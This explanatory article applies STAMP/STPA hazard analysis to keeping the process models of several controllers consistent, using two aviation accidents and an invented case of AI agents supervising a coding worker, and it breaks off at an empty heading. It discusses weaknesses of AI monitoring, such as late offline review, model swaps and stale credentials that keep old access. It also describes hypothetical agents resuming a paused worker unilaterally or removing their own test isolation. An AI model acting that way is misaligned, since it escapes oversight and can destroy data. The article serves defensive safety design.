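# Keeping the process models of several AI controllers consistent

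## What a process model is and why several controllers must agree

In systems-safety engineering, a process model is a controller's representation of the current state of the thing it controls and how that thing will respond to commands. The controller may be a person, a program or an AI system. The idea comes from control theory and is central to STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended, whereas older safety methods mostly look for the part that broke. Control is often lost because a controller makes a sound decision based on an inaccurate process model.

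Companies now use AI agents to work on their software. These agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. People and other AI agents supervise this work. Each supervisor is a controller whose controlled process includes an AI system doing a task. When several supervisors watch the same work, each has its own process model of it, and nothing guarantees that these models match the work or one another.

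### The control loop

A thermostat heating a room is a simple example of a control loop. The thermostat is the controller, the room is the controlled process, and switching the heating element on or off is the control action. A sensor returns the temperature as feedback. The process model contains only the current temperature, the setpoint, and perhaps a few laws about how temperature changes. In their handbook for STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call the rules for choosing commands based on the process model the "control algorithm". The thermostat needs only one or two such rules, such as switching the heater on when the stored temperature is below the setpoint.

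That rule uses only the stored temperature. If the sensor is beside a sunny window, the heater stays off even when people at the other end of the room are cold. The sensor accurately reports the temperature around it, the rule is sensible and the heater works, but the model of the room is wrong.

According to Leveson, a controller of any process needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Whether the controller is a machine or a person, the model must specify how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can change state. Calling this information the controller's "beliefs" does not imply that the controller has a mind, since the term covers a number in a thermostat's memory as well as an operator's hunch.

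A false process model can lead a controller to give an unsafe command, withhold one that safety requires, give the right one too early or too late, or hold it for the wrong length of time. A bad control algorithm can produce the same four outcomes even when the model is accurate, so an investigator can't tell from the command alone whether the model or the algorithm needs repair.

### Chains of command and peers

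Real systems stack these loops. In an airliner, the flight crew commands the automation, and the automation commands the brakes and engines. The automation is therefore both a controller and part of the crew's controlled process. A control structure is a map of all the controllers, their control actions and their feedback.

Controllers higher in the control structure need broader but less detailed process models. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know the condition of the safety equipment and how well trained the workforce is. The chief executive of the parent company has a much less detailed model of any one refinery, but needs one that covers all of them. A controller's position in the structure shows its authority but doesn't guarantee that others will obey it. For example, air traffic control has authority over pilots, but they may disregard an instruction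 when the safety of the flight requires it.

Controllers can also act on the same process with none in command of the others. Leveson and Thomas compare this arrangement with a chain of command. Peers act fast because, if each of several operators can abort an operation directly, whoever sees the danger first can end it. But responsibility is divided among them, and each has to guess what the others will do. A chain makes responsibilities clearer, but the controller at the top reacts more slowly and depends on the one in the middle. Many designs combine the two, as when pilots who normally brake through the automation can bypass it in an emergency.

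A system with two controllers can have flaws that a lone thermostat cannot. The diagram of control flaws in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* includes conflicting control actions and missing or wrong communication with another controller. Leveson cites the ergonomist Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents concentrate in overlap areas, where two controllers act on the same process, and boundary areas, where they act on adjoining ones. At one iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. A study that Leplat cites found that 67 percent of the steel industry's technical incidents with material damage occurred where activities overlapped, although these areas made up a small share of all activity areas. Leveson reports the figure third-hand and it covers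 a single industry, so it can't serve as an estimate for software, but it does make shared control a sensible place to look first.

### What counts as a correct model

Leveson considers a process model correct when it is consistent with both the current state of the process and the models that other controllers are using.

A controller's model has to cover the other controllers as well as the process. Two controllers that both hold the true value of the same variable automatically agree on it, but no sensor on the process will correct a controller's mistaken belief that another controller is dealing with a problem. Before the loss of a Milstar military satellite, each group that tested the launcher's software thought another group was testing it with the actual data tape, and nobody was. Controllers can also disagree because of timing. If two controllers receive the same news ten minutes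 apart, their models differ for those ten minutes, and either may issue a command during that time.

Agreement alone does not prevent accidents either. The operators and designers of the Shell Moerdijk chemical plant, which exploded in 2014, both believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

The refinery manager and the chief executive can have very different process models and both be right. No model is complete in an absolute sense, and Leveson's standard is that a model be complete enough that acting on it violates no safety constraint. In practice, this means that several controllers' models must agree on whatever their commands jointly depend on, and working out what that is takes most of the effort.

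Leveson names four ways in which a model comes to differ from the process:

- The model is wrong from the start, through bad design or, for a person, bad training. A thermostat whose installer connects it to a cooling unit will chill a cold room for ever.
- Feedback is missing or incorrect. In several major accidents, Three Mile Island among them, a signal showed only that a valve had received power, and operators took it to mean that the valve had moved.
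- Feedback arrives intact and the controller processes it wrongly. On the rocket Ariane 501, the attitude control software interpreted an error message as flight data.
- Nobody has allowed for time lag. The model was right at its last update and the process has since moved on, which makes it a stale model.

Measurement error adds a smaller, constant discrepancy, because a controller has to infer true values from measured ones. The causes also combine. If a supervisor receives updates that are both late and incomplete, faster delivery will fix only the lateness.

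### When the controller is an AI system

Ordinary software may keep its process model in program variables, as Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. An engineer can list these variables, print their values and compare them with the plant's actual state, but an AI system built on a language model provides no such list.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to AI controllers. A human controller's process model is the person's internal understanding from education and experience. An AI controller's process model is "the AI's understanding of how the controlled process works", based on pre-training (the initial learning from very large amounts of data), post-training (later training that shapes behaviour) or further fine-tuning. The definition is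 useful, but the paper does little more with it, because it concentrates on human controllers, with the AI inside the controlled process, and leaves automated AI controllers and the dynamics among several agents out of scope. Its catalogue of process model errors therefore describes people who misjudge an AI system, for example by underestimating its capabilities. An AI supervisor could plausibly make the same mistakes about an AI worker, but the paper doesn't examine that case.

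The definition also covers only half of what Leveson asks a model to contain. Training can teach an agent how databases generally behave, but not whether a particular database is locked right now. The agent has to learn the current state from its context window, the text it works from during a task. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that this window holds all the inputs and outputs of the interaction: prompts, the model's own responses, and calls to other software. An AI controller's beliefs are therefore held in both the trained network and the context window, and the two can conflict.

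Bellay and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. An overloaded context window can make an agent lose track of its objectives and safety rules. An agent may rely on what it learned in training over newer information in its context. It may also hold misconceptions about other agents, because of deception or because someone has altered one of them. Their short position paper gives no failure rates, and models have improved a good deal since it appeared, but an agent's beliefs still come from its training and its context window.

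Such a system can have a model even though nobody wrote one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The agent's policy, the mapping from situations and goals to actions, encodes that model. The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

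The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices between bets. A command succeeds with some unknown probability p. The proof gives the agent a goal that it can meet by issuing the command n times and getting either at most k successes or more than k. The agent's first action must commit it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so as k rises, its choice switches near n times p. If p is 0.9 and n is 10, an ideal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 8, where that bet wins with probability 0.74. At k = 9 it switches to "at most k", which wins with probability 0.65. An observer can therefore infer the agent's estimate of p from the switch at 9 out of 10.

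Agents that randomise blur the flip without hiding it. Let δ measure how far the agent may fall short, so that its chance of reaching any goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, with δ below one half. For a fully observed environment, Cifuentes shows that the estimate of p is off by at most

√(2p(1 − p)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.27 for n = 10 and about 0.014 for n = 1,000.

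Someone designing supervision can therefore, in principle, recover an agent's process model by questioning the agent, even when nobody can inspect the model directly. But the conditions are demanding, because the agent must be near-optimal over an enormous family of goals and the environment's probabilities must stay fixed over time. The method also recovers only how the agent expects the process to behave, not what state the agent believes the process is in now.

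The assumption of fixed probabilities is the most likely to fail in practice, because AI developers replace their models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The hazards they describe include a "model swap discontinuity", in which an upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring stays calibrated to the previous model. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring their agents offline, reviewing sessions after they end, so a warning can arrive after the code has been added to the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that either problem occurs in practice.

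A swap can also put the new version into the monitoring agent. The worker then behaves exactly as it did before, but the monitor's trained expectations about it are different. The monitor's written instructions may carry over word for word, but no one has a list of its old expectations to compare with the new ones.

### An invented example: the worker, the lead, the monitor and the officer

In this invented example, a company runs an online shop, and a worker agent changes the shop's code. A lead agent hands out the tasks, and a monitoring agent checks the worker's commands for signs of danger. The lead and the monitor are peers in an overlap area, where either can pause or resume the worker. A human safety officer stands above all three agents and can stop everything.

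The worker is moving customer records to a new database, and the shop can't take orders until the move is complete. The monitor reads the worker's script and finds that the next step deletes the old records before anyone has checked the copy. It pauses the worker and starts writing a report for the officer. The lead receives only the status "paused". Nearly every earlier pause in its records was a brief automatic one that needed no follow-up, and the shop is losing orders, so the lead resumes the worker. It doesn't tell the monitor. The monitor's model still shows the worker as paused, so the monitor marks its report as not urgent and doesn't pause the worker again. The officer reads that the worker is paused and doesn't use the stop command. The worker deletes the old records, and the copy turns out to be incomplete.

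Each agent's decision was reasonable given what it believed. The monitor paused the worker because it expected a dangerous deletion next, and the lead resumed the worker because it thought the pause was routine and was losing the shop orders. The lead knew the worker's status but not why the monitor had paused it. The monitor knew the reason, but its record of the worker's status was out of date once the lead resumed the worker, and it passed the outdated status to the officer. A more cautious lead would have had a drawback too, since a lead that never resumed the worker would keep the shop shut after every routine pause. The lead never received a short message giving the reason for the pause, and the monitor never received one saying that the worker had been resumed.

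## How mismatched models led to two aviation disasters

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In both cases, several controllers shared responsibility for the same aircraft, and recordings and testimony show much of what each of them believed.

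### The collision over Überlingen

Air traffic control in Zurich was directing both aircraft. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which reads the height of nearby aircraft from their transponders and recalculates every second when they will be closest. At cruising height, TCAS gives a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, which warns the crew but does not command a manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, it gives a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The two aircraft's units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Neither unit received the controller's instructions, and the controller received nothing from the units.

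The controller was working alone that night at two workstations, each with its own radio frequency. Technicians were altering the computer system, which left him without his main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. Nobody had told him explicitly that the visual alert was off, so he may have taken its absence to mean there was no conflict.

The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the sequence, in UTC, in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

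- 21:30:11. The Tupolev's crew called Zurich for the first time and reported a height of 36,000 feet. The Boeing had reached the same height 21 seconds earlier with Zurich's permission, but its crew hadn't reported levelling off, and no rule required them to. The controller didn't notice that the two aircraft, 64 nautical miles apart, were converging at right angles. His printed flight strips showed no point common to both routes, so he could have found the conflict only with the radar picture. He gave no command and concentrated on a delayed Airbus, which he had to guide towards Friedrichshafen from the other workstation.
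- 21:33:18. The Tupolev's crew saw an aircraft on their TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away, and began discussing its position and height. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev, since the copilot left his seat for the lavatory a minute later.
- 21:33:24. A conflict alert went off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe. The controllers there now had an accurate model of the danger, but Zurich was in charge of both aircraft. They phoned Zurich eleven times and never got through. Their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own area, so they didn't broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency.
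- 21:34:42. TCAS gave a traffic advisory on both aircraft. The Tupolev's crew had just seen that the other aircraft was at their own height, and they probably expected to have to manoeuvre. They didn't yet know in which direction. The controller had no indication of the advisories.
- 21:34:49. The controller had now seen the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. He expected the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet and gave it no instruction. The Tupolev's captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, ordered the descent before the eight-second message had ended.
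- 21:34:56. Just as the controller finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Its calculations assumed that each crew would start to comply within five seconds. The Boeing's crew did so. They were on the same frequency as the Tupolev and could have heard the controller send it down. The Tupolev's crew had no equivalent information, because the Boeing's crew hadn't spoken on the frequency since the Tupolev joined it.
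- 21:35:03. A third pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit had pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain had replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody had acknowledged the controller's first instruction, so he repeated it more emphatically, unaware of the TCAS command. The two pilots flying the aircraft took this as confirmation and continued the descent.
- 21:35:13. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock position and at 36,000 feet. In fact it was at ten o'clock and descending. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the latest image showed the Boeing only 100 feet low, which was within tolerance. He saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and went back to the Airbus.
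- 21:35:19. The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller didn't hear it.
- 21:35:24. TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb faster, and only the third pilot remarked on it. Both aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in height. They collided eight seconds later at 34,890 feet.

Leveson writes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed air traffic control. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, confirmed by simulation that the initial TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had obeyed them accurately. The claim about air traffic control needs some interpretation, because the controller gave the Boeing no avoidance command. If both crews had followed him, the Boeing's crew would have ignored their TCAS command and held their assigned height while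 the Tupolev descended.

Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how each combination would have ended. The estimate for a climbing Tupolev and a level Boeing assumes a five-second reaction and a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, the standard response to a TCAS climb command.

| | Boeing stays at 36,000 feet, as air traffic control had assigned | Boeing descends, as TCAS commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev descends, as the controller commanded | Miss by about 1,100 feet | Collision |
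| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commanded | Miss by roughly 700 feet | Safe miss in Eurocontrol's simulation |

Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision. The controller gave the instruction late, since a normal descent had to begin by 21:33:49 to preserve the required separation. The instruction would still have prevented the crash if the Boeing had stayed level.

When a crew did the opposite of what TCAS commanded, the installed version could reverse its commands, telling the aircraft it had told to climb to descend and the other to climb, but its logic did not trigger a reversal that night. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, the modified logic would have triggered a reversal and produced enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed the new command.

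### Which command had priority

The Tupolev's captain had to choose between two conflicting commands, and the rules in force supported either choice. The International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) flight procedures let pilots exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, but an ICAO technical annex required them to avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its advisories. The Tupolev's own manual called visual lookout and the correct execution of controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions, and listed the response to a "climb" command as a recommendation. Another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS.

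In October 1998, the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already advised in a training leaflet that pilots who receive conflicting commands should follow TCAS. But the leaflet was guidance for operators and didn't override the manual in the Tupolev's cockpit.

Since November 2003, ICAO procedures have required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Preferring TCAS in the last seconds before a collision makes sense because it recalculates every second, while the Zurich radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, whereas a controller who commands only one aircraft can't be sure what the other will do.

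The priority rule specifies what pilots should do but includes no way to notify the controller of an advisory. Even under the rules in force in 2002, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its assigned path to obey TCAS. At Überlingen, the Boeing did so seconds after 21:34:56, and the controller never learned of it.

TCAS equipment could already send advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated this function by 2002. Aviation specialists have since argued over whether controllers should see the advisories. Supporters point out that pilots report them late or not at all. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio channel was busy. Opponents reply that a message from TCAS shows what it has commanded, not what the crew is doing. A controller who saw "climb" beside the Tupolev could have concluded that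 it was climbing. They add that messages may arrive late, and that it would be unclear whether responsibility passes when the message appears or when the pilot reports.

At Überlingen, such a message would have come too late to prevent the first instruction, which ended as the advisories began. If it had arrived with the next radar update, at about 21:35:00, the controller would have had three seconds to read it before he repeated the instruction. Some European control centres now display the advisories, but ICAO doesn't require it.

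### The shootdown over northern Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition patrolled a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. An AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, tracked the flights. Its en route controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and a second controller handled those inside it. A surveillance officer led the team that identified unknown aircraft. An airborne commander, also on board, represented the air force command on the ground.

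The two Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s and checked in with the en route controller. The rules required a handover to the zone controller, but crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Most helicopter flights went only to Zakhu, a village just inside the border, and two handovers in a few minutes seemed wasteful. That day the helicopters carried senior officers much further, to the town of Irbil. Their pilots reported that they were going from "Whiskey" to "Lima". The en route controller didn't know which town Lima was and didn't look it up.

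Mountains then hid the helicopters from the radar. The surveillance officer placed an arrow at their last known position on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the en route and zone controllers. The senior director didn't respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. A minute after the F-15s entered the zone, the en route controller removed the helicopters' symbol from the display.

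The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly aircraft had entered before them. Their orders required fighters to search the zone first, and nobody had told them about an official exception for the helicopters. Their daily flight sheet listed no helicopters either. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, the zone controller answered "clean there", meaning he saw nothing. After a second report, he answered "hits there", which confirmed a radar return without identifying it. The phrase for a friendly aircraft was "paint there". The lead pilot flew past at more than 500 miles an hour and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and both pilots fired.

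Leveson collected testimony showing how differently the people involved understood the job of tracking the helicopters:

| Person | What they believed |
|---|---|
| Surveillance officer | Her section tracked aircraft south of the 36th parallel, and the other controllers tracked those in the zone to the north |
| Other AWACS controllers | Surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere |
| En route controller | Handover rules applied only to fighters, and the helicopters were still near the edge of the zone |
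| AWACS mission crew commander | Nobody had the specific job of monitoring helicopters |
| Airborne commander | The AWACS tracked helicopters only as a courtesy, and these had landed |
| Black Hawk pilots | The AWACS was tracking them and understood their route codes |

Air Force regulations made surveillance responsible for tracking unknown aircraft throughout the zone. Many of the witnesses faced possible court-martial, so their accounts may partly be attempts to excuse themselves. But the Black Hawk pilots' use of route codes suggests that they expected the AWACS to follow them, since they otherwise had little reason to report their route in code.

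The pilots couldn't correct one another's mistakes by radio. The F-15s normally used radios that jumped rapidly between frequencies to defeat jamming. The standing orders listed aircraft that couldn't use this mode and told F-15 pilots to switch to ordinary radio when any of those aircraft was in the zone, but the list omitted the Black Hawks. One of the two helicopters had an older, incompatible version of the radio. The other had the right version, but the air command had declined to give the Army helicopters the codes needed to synchronise it. The helicopters had also stayed on the en route frequency, so even an ordinary transmission on the zone frequency wouldn't have reached them.

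The Army controlled its Black Hawks through an Army centre, while the Air Force controlled its F-15s and AWACS through a separate air command. The general in charge of the task force was above both, and the F-15 pilots were four levels below him, under an airborne commander, a mission director on the ground and the head of the air command. The air command also formally had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone, but its representatives didn't treat them as part of its operations.

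The general approved the helicopters' trip to Irbil in writing the day before. His headquarters passed the approval back to the Army centre, but there was no procedure for passing it to the people who wrote the daily flight orders. The common commander therefore knew about the flight, but the F-15 pilots he commanded didn't.

After the shootdown, the coalition required AWACS control for all flights in the zone and told its controllers to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters regularly. Helicopter pilots had to monitor the common frequency and confirm radio contact at least every 20 minutes while airborne. Fighters stayed on ordinary radio until the Black Hawks had compatible sets.

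### Overlap and boundary areas

Leplat distinguishes overlap areas, where controllers share a process, from boundary areas, where their processes adjoin. This distinction helps explain both accidents. In the last 36 seconds before the collision, the Tupolev was in an overlap area because the controller and TCAS were both commanding its height. Overlap areas also include functions that two controllers must perform together. Leveson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed in Bangalore, India. One pilot switched off his flight director, a guidance system, and assumed the copilot would do the same. The copilot left his on, so the automatic throttle didn't enter the mode that controls speed during an approach.

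Responsibility in boundary areas is often unclear. The Black Hawks normally flew along the edge of the no-fly zone, where procedures were poorly defined. The airspace controlled by Zurich and Karlsruhe also met at a boundary, though responsibility there was clear. Karlsruhe's controllers knew that Zurich had to act, but they had no working way to alert Zurich.

Overlap areas and boundaries need different checks. A designer needs to check what happens when both controllers give a command in an overlap area. The greater danger at a boundary, in these cases, was that neither controller would give one. An aircraft can be in both kinds of area at once, as the Black Hawks were when they crossed the edge of the zone and several AWACS controllers could have tracked them.

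In Leplat's steel-industry data, 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in overlap areas. Leveson says only that these areas made up a small percentage of all activity areas, so we can't tell how much more dangerous they were. If they made up 20 percent, each would have had, on average, about eight times as many of these incidents as an area without shared activity. If they made up 40 percent, each would have had about three times as many.

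Jean-Marie Faverge, whom Leveson also cites, suggested that trouble at a boundary grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their common manager, because the added distance makes communication harder. The Black Hawk case fits this idea but also shows that the number of levels isn't the whole explanation. The information reached the top in time, but the Air Force side did not pass it down, so a shorter hierarchy with the same missing link could have failed too. A direct message between the two commands' flight planners would have fixed the problem without changing the common manager's place in the hierarchy.

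### Other causes

BFU named two immediate causes of the Überlingen collision. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction even though it contradicted the TCAS command. The underlying causes were contradictory rules for TCAS and two management failures in Zurich. Management hadn't ensured that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller resting while the other worked alone. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management.

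Several of these problems came before the conflicting commands. The second controller had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, so nobody was there to notice what his colleague missed. The backup telephone was faulty, and the remaining controller spent time on seven failed calls to Friedrichshafen. The visual alert normally appeared 120 seconds before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. Based on the recorded distances, it would have appeared at about 21:33:00, some 50 seconds before the last moment for a normal descent. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it. Better staffing or working equipment could therefore have kept the crew from having to choose between two commands.

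Training also mattered. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS commands in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had learned the theory and practised on the ground, but not in a simulator, and their company said they had never encountered a TCAS event in flight.

The official inquiry into the Black Hawk shootdown identified even more factors, 130 in total. The F-15s' electronic identification system failed to recognise the helicopters as friendly, and investigators never fully explained why. The helicopters were using the identification code for flights outside the zone, but an Air Force task force concluded that the F-15s should have received a reply anyway. In the fighter pilots' last recognition training, only 5 percent of the slides showed helicopters, and the Army's photographs showed them from the ground. The AWACS team was on its first day working together and had completed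 one of its two required simulator sessions.

The F-15 pilots also broke the rules for opening fire. The lead pilot didn't make a second identification pass or establish that the helicopters had hostile intent, and he fired without waiting for the airborne commander's approval. Some writers blame rivalry with F-16 pilots who were due to arrive soon after, although Leveson cautions that nobody can establish the pilots' motives. Her method is designed to look for failures of control, so finding them here is weak evidence for her theory of accidents. The BFU's investigators reached similar conclusions about conflicting commands without using her method, so their inquiry is more independent support.

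Even if the lead F-15 pilot had asked the airborne commander for permission to attack, as the rules required, the helicopters might not have been saved. The commander thought the Black Hawks had landed, and he later testified that he couldn't read the symbols on his radar screen. But the request would have slowed the attack, which took only seven minutes from the first radar contact. The helicopters were flying slowly and posed no immediate threat, so the pilots could have waited while the AWACS crew tried to work out whose they were.

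## Listing the controllers and what each must believe

In the online shop example, the lead agent resumed the worker without knowing why the monitor had paused it. A designer could have found that gap before the agents ran, by writing down every command in the system and working out what its controller needs to know before giving it. STPA provides a procedure for this, which Leveson and Thomas divide into four steps:

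1. Define the purpose of the analysis, meaning the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so it needn't involve injury. The shop has at least three:

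- L-1: The company permanently loses customer records.
- L-2: Customer records reach people who have no right to them.
- L-3: The shop loses orders.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the designer's control are at their worst. The shop's hazards might be:

- H-1: No set of customer records exists that anyone has verified as complete. [L-1]
- H-2: The worker has access to live data that its task doesn't require. [L-1, L-2]
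- H-3: The shop can't take orders for longer than the planned outage. [L-3]

H-1 is a hazard because the unchecked copy may be incomplete when the worker deletes the old records. It doesn't always end in a loss, since the company loses nothing if the copy happens to be complete.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual components in the hazards. "The monitor fails to pause the worker" is a possible cause of H-1, and a designer who listed it as the hazard would examine the monitor closely and might never examine the lead. They also suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", since the list should define what unsafe means.

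Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-1, the company must always have a set of records that someone has verified as complete. A further constraint is that if this fails, someone must detect the problem and recover the records. Neither constraint specifies a solution such as a backup service, because choosing one this early can hide better options.

Pausing the worker protects against H-1 but prolongs the outage in H-3. Both hazards need to be on the list, because without H-3 the analysis will favour a supervisor that pauses everything.

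### The control structure

In a control structure diagram, command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. The diagram shows what controllers can tell one another, not the wiring, so "pause" is a single arrow even if the command passes through three programs. In the shop, the officer can stop all the agents, the lead can assign tasks, the lead and the monitor can each pause or resume the worker, and the worker can run commands and edit code and data.

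This list is missing a controller. None of the four controllers sets the worker's permissions, the version of the AI model it runs on, or the test environment where it rehearses the database move. The test environment is a copy of the shop that should have no connection to the live records. Suppose a platform team of human engineers sets all three. The team never watches the worker, but it is still a controller because its decisions change what the worker can do.

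Leveson and Thomas derive each controller's beliefs from its responsibilities. One of their examples is the computer that controls an airliner's wheel brakes. It has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to know whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel speeds can indicate. It also has to brake automatically on landing, so it needs to know whether the aircraft has landed. Switches that detect weight on the wheels can help with that.

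Two accidents show why the source of a belief matters as much as the belief. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight switches didn't activate, and the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which accelerated the aircraft into a highway embankment. Conversely, the Mars Polar Lander's software registered a landing too early, because sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave false signals as they unfolded. The software then shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

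### From commands to beliefs

The third step of STPA is to state when each command would be unsafe. One such statement for the lead's "resume" command is "The lead resumes the worker while the worker's next step would delete the only verified records [H-1]." It specifies the controller, the command, the way the command goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard.

The circumstances must be facts about the system, not the controller's beliefs. "The lead resumes the worker because it thinks the pause was routine" would be a bad entry because it gives only one possible cause. The lead might also resume the worker because a report got lost or because it confused two workers.

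But to give the command safely, the lead needs to know every fact in the circumstances. For the statement about "resume", the lead must therefore know what the worker's next step is, whether that step deletes records, and whether anyone has verified the copy.

The other ways a command can go wrong add to what the lead needs to know. If the lead withholds "resume" after the danger has passed, the outage lasts longer than necessary [H-3], so the lead needs to know whether the reason for the pause still applies. It may also resume the worker too early, while the officer is still reading the monitor's report, so it needs to know whether a review is under way. The command's duration doesn't matter because "resume" is a single event.

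Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action in the analysis even when a safeguard exists. In the shop, a wrong "resume" can cause harm even though the monitor can pause the worker again. The monitor didn't do so in the example, because its record still showed the worker as paused.

This work becomes repetitive as the number of commands grows. *Extending and automating a systems-theoretic hazard analysis for requirements generation and analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gave STPA a formal mathematical structure and automated parts of it. Its methods can also detect conflicts between a system's safety requirements and its other requirements. In the shop, the requirement "never resume until someone has verified the copy" could conflict with "resume within five minutes of any pause".

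The designer can then collect the answers in a table with one row per belief. The entries below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Belief | Who holds it | Source | Maximum age | Who may change the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker has permission to do | Lead, monitor, platform team | The permission system, plus a test that forbidden actions fail | One minute, with a new check before any deletion | Platform team |
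| Which model version the worker runs on | Monitor, officer, platform team | A label that the platform attaches to each session | One session | Platform team |
| Whether the test environment is isolated from live records | Worker, monitor | An attempted connection that should fail | One test run | Platform team, and the worker if it can edit network settings |
| Who has paused the worker, and why | Lead, monitor, officer | A shared record of pauses | None: the controller reads it when giving a command | Lead, monitor |
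| Whether the copy of the records is complete | Lead, monitor, worker | A comparison program that the worker can't edit | Until either set of records changes | Worker |

The maximum age depends on how quickly the fact can change and how much damage a command could do in the meantime. A maximum age of one session is enough for the model version only if the platform team never swaps models during a session.

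Comparing the second column with the last shows which messages the system needs. A controller must be told when another controller changes a fact it relies on. The lead and the monitor can both change who has paused the worker, so each has to tell the other. The isolation row shows a different problem, because a worker that can edit network settings can remove the isolation that makes its own tests safe. The designer should probably take that permission away.

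The first row includes a test because a permission system can itself be wrong about what an agent can do. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario where an engineer narrows an agent's permissions, but the agent keeps its old access through a credential issued before the change.

The last step of STPA looks for loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues use a version with four questions, which can be applied to the officer's "stop" command:

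- Could the officer have correct information and still decide wrongly or too slowly?
- Could the officer's information be missing, late or wrong?
- Could the officer give the command without it reaching the worker?
- Could the command reach the worker without ending the work, for example because a script that the worker has already started keeps deleting records?

If the command gets lost or the script keeps running, the officer may also come to believe, wrongly, that the work has stopped. The table therefore needs another row for whether the worker has actually stopped. Its source should be a list of the programs still running, because a record that the officer sent the command doesn't show that it worked. The officer also needs to know whether the worker is halfway through an operation, since stopping it between deleting old data and writing new data could cause the loss the officer wants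 to prevent.

### Fleming's consistency condition

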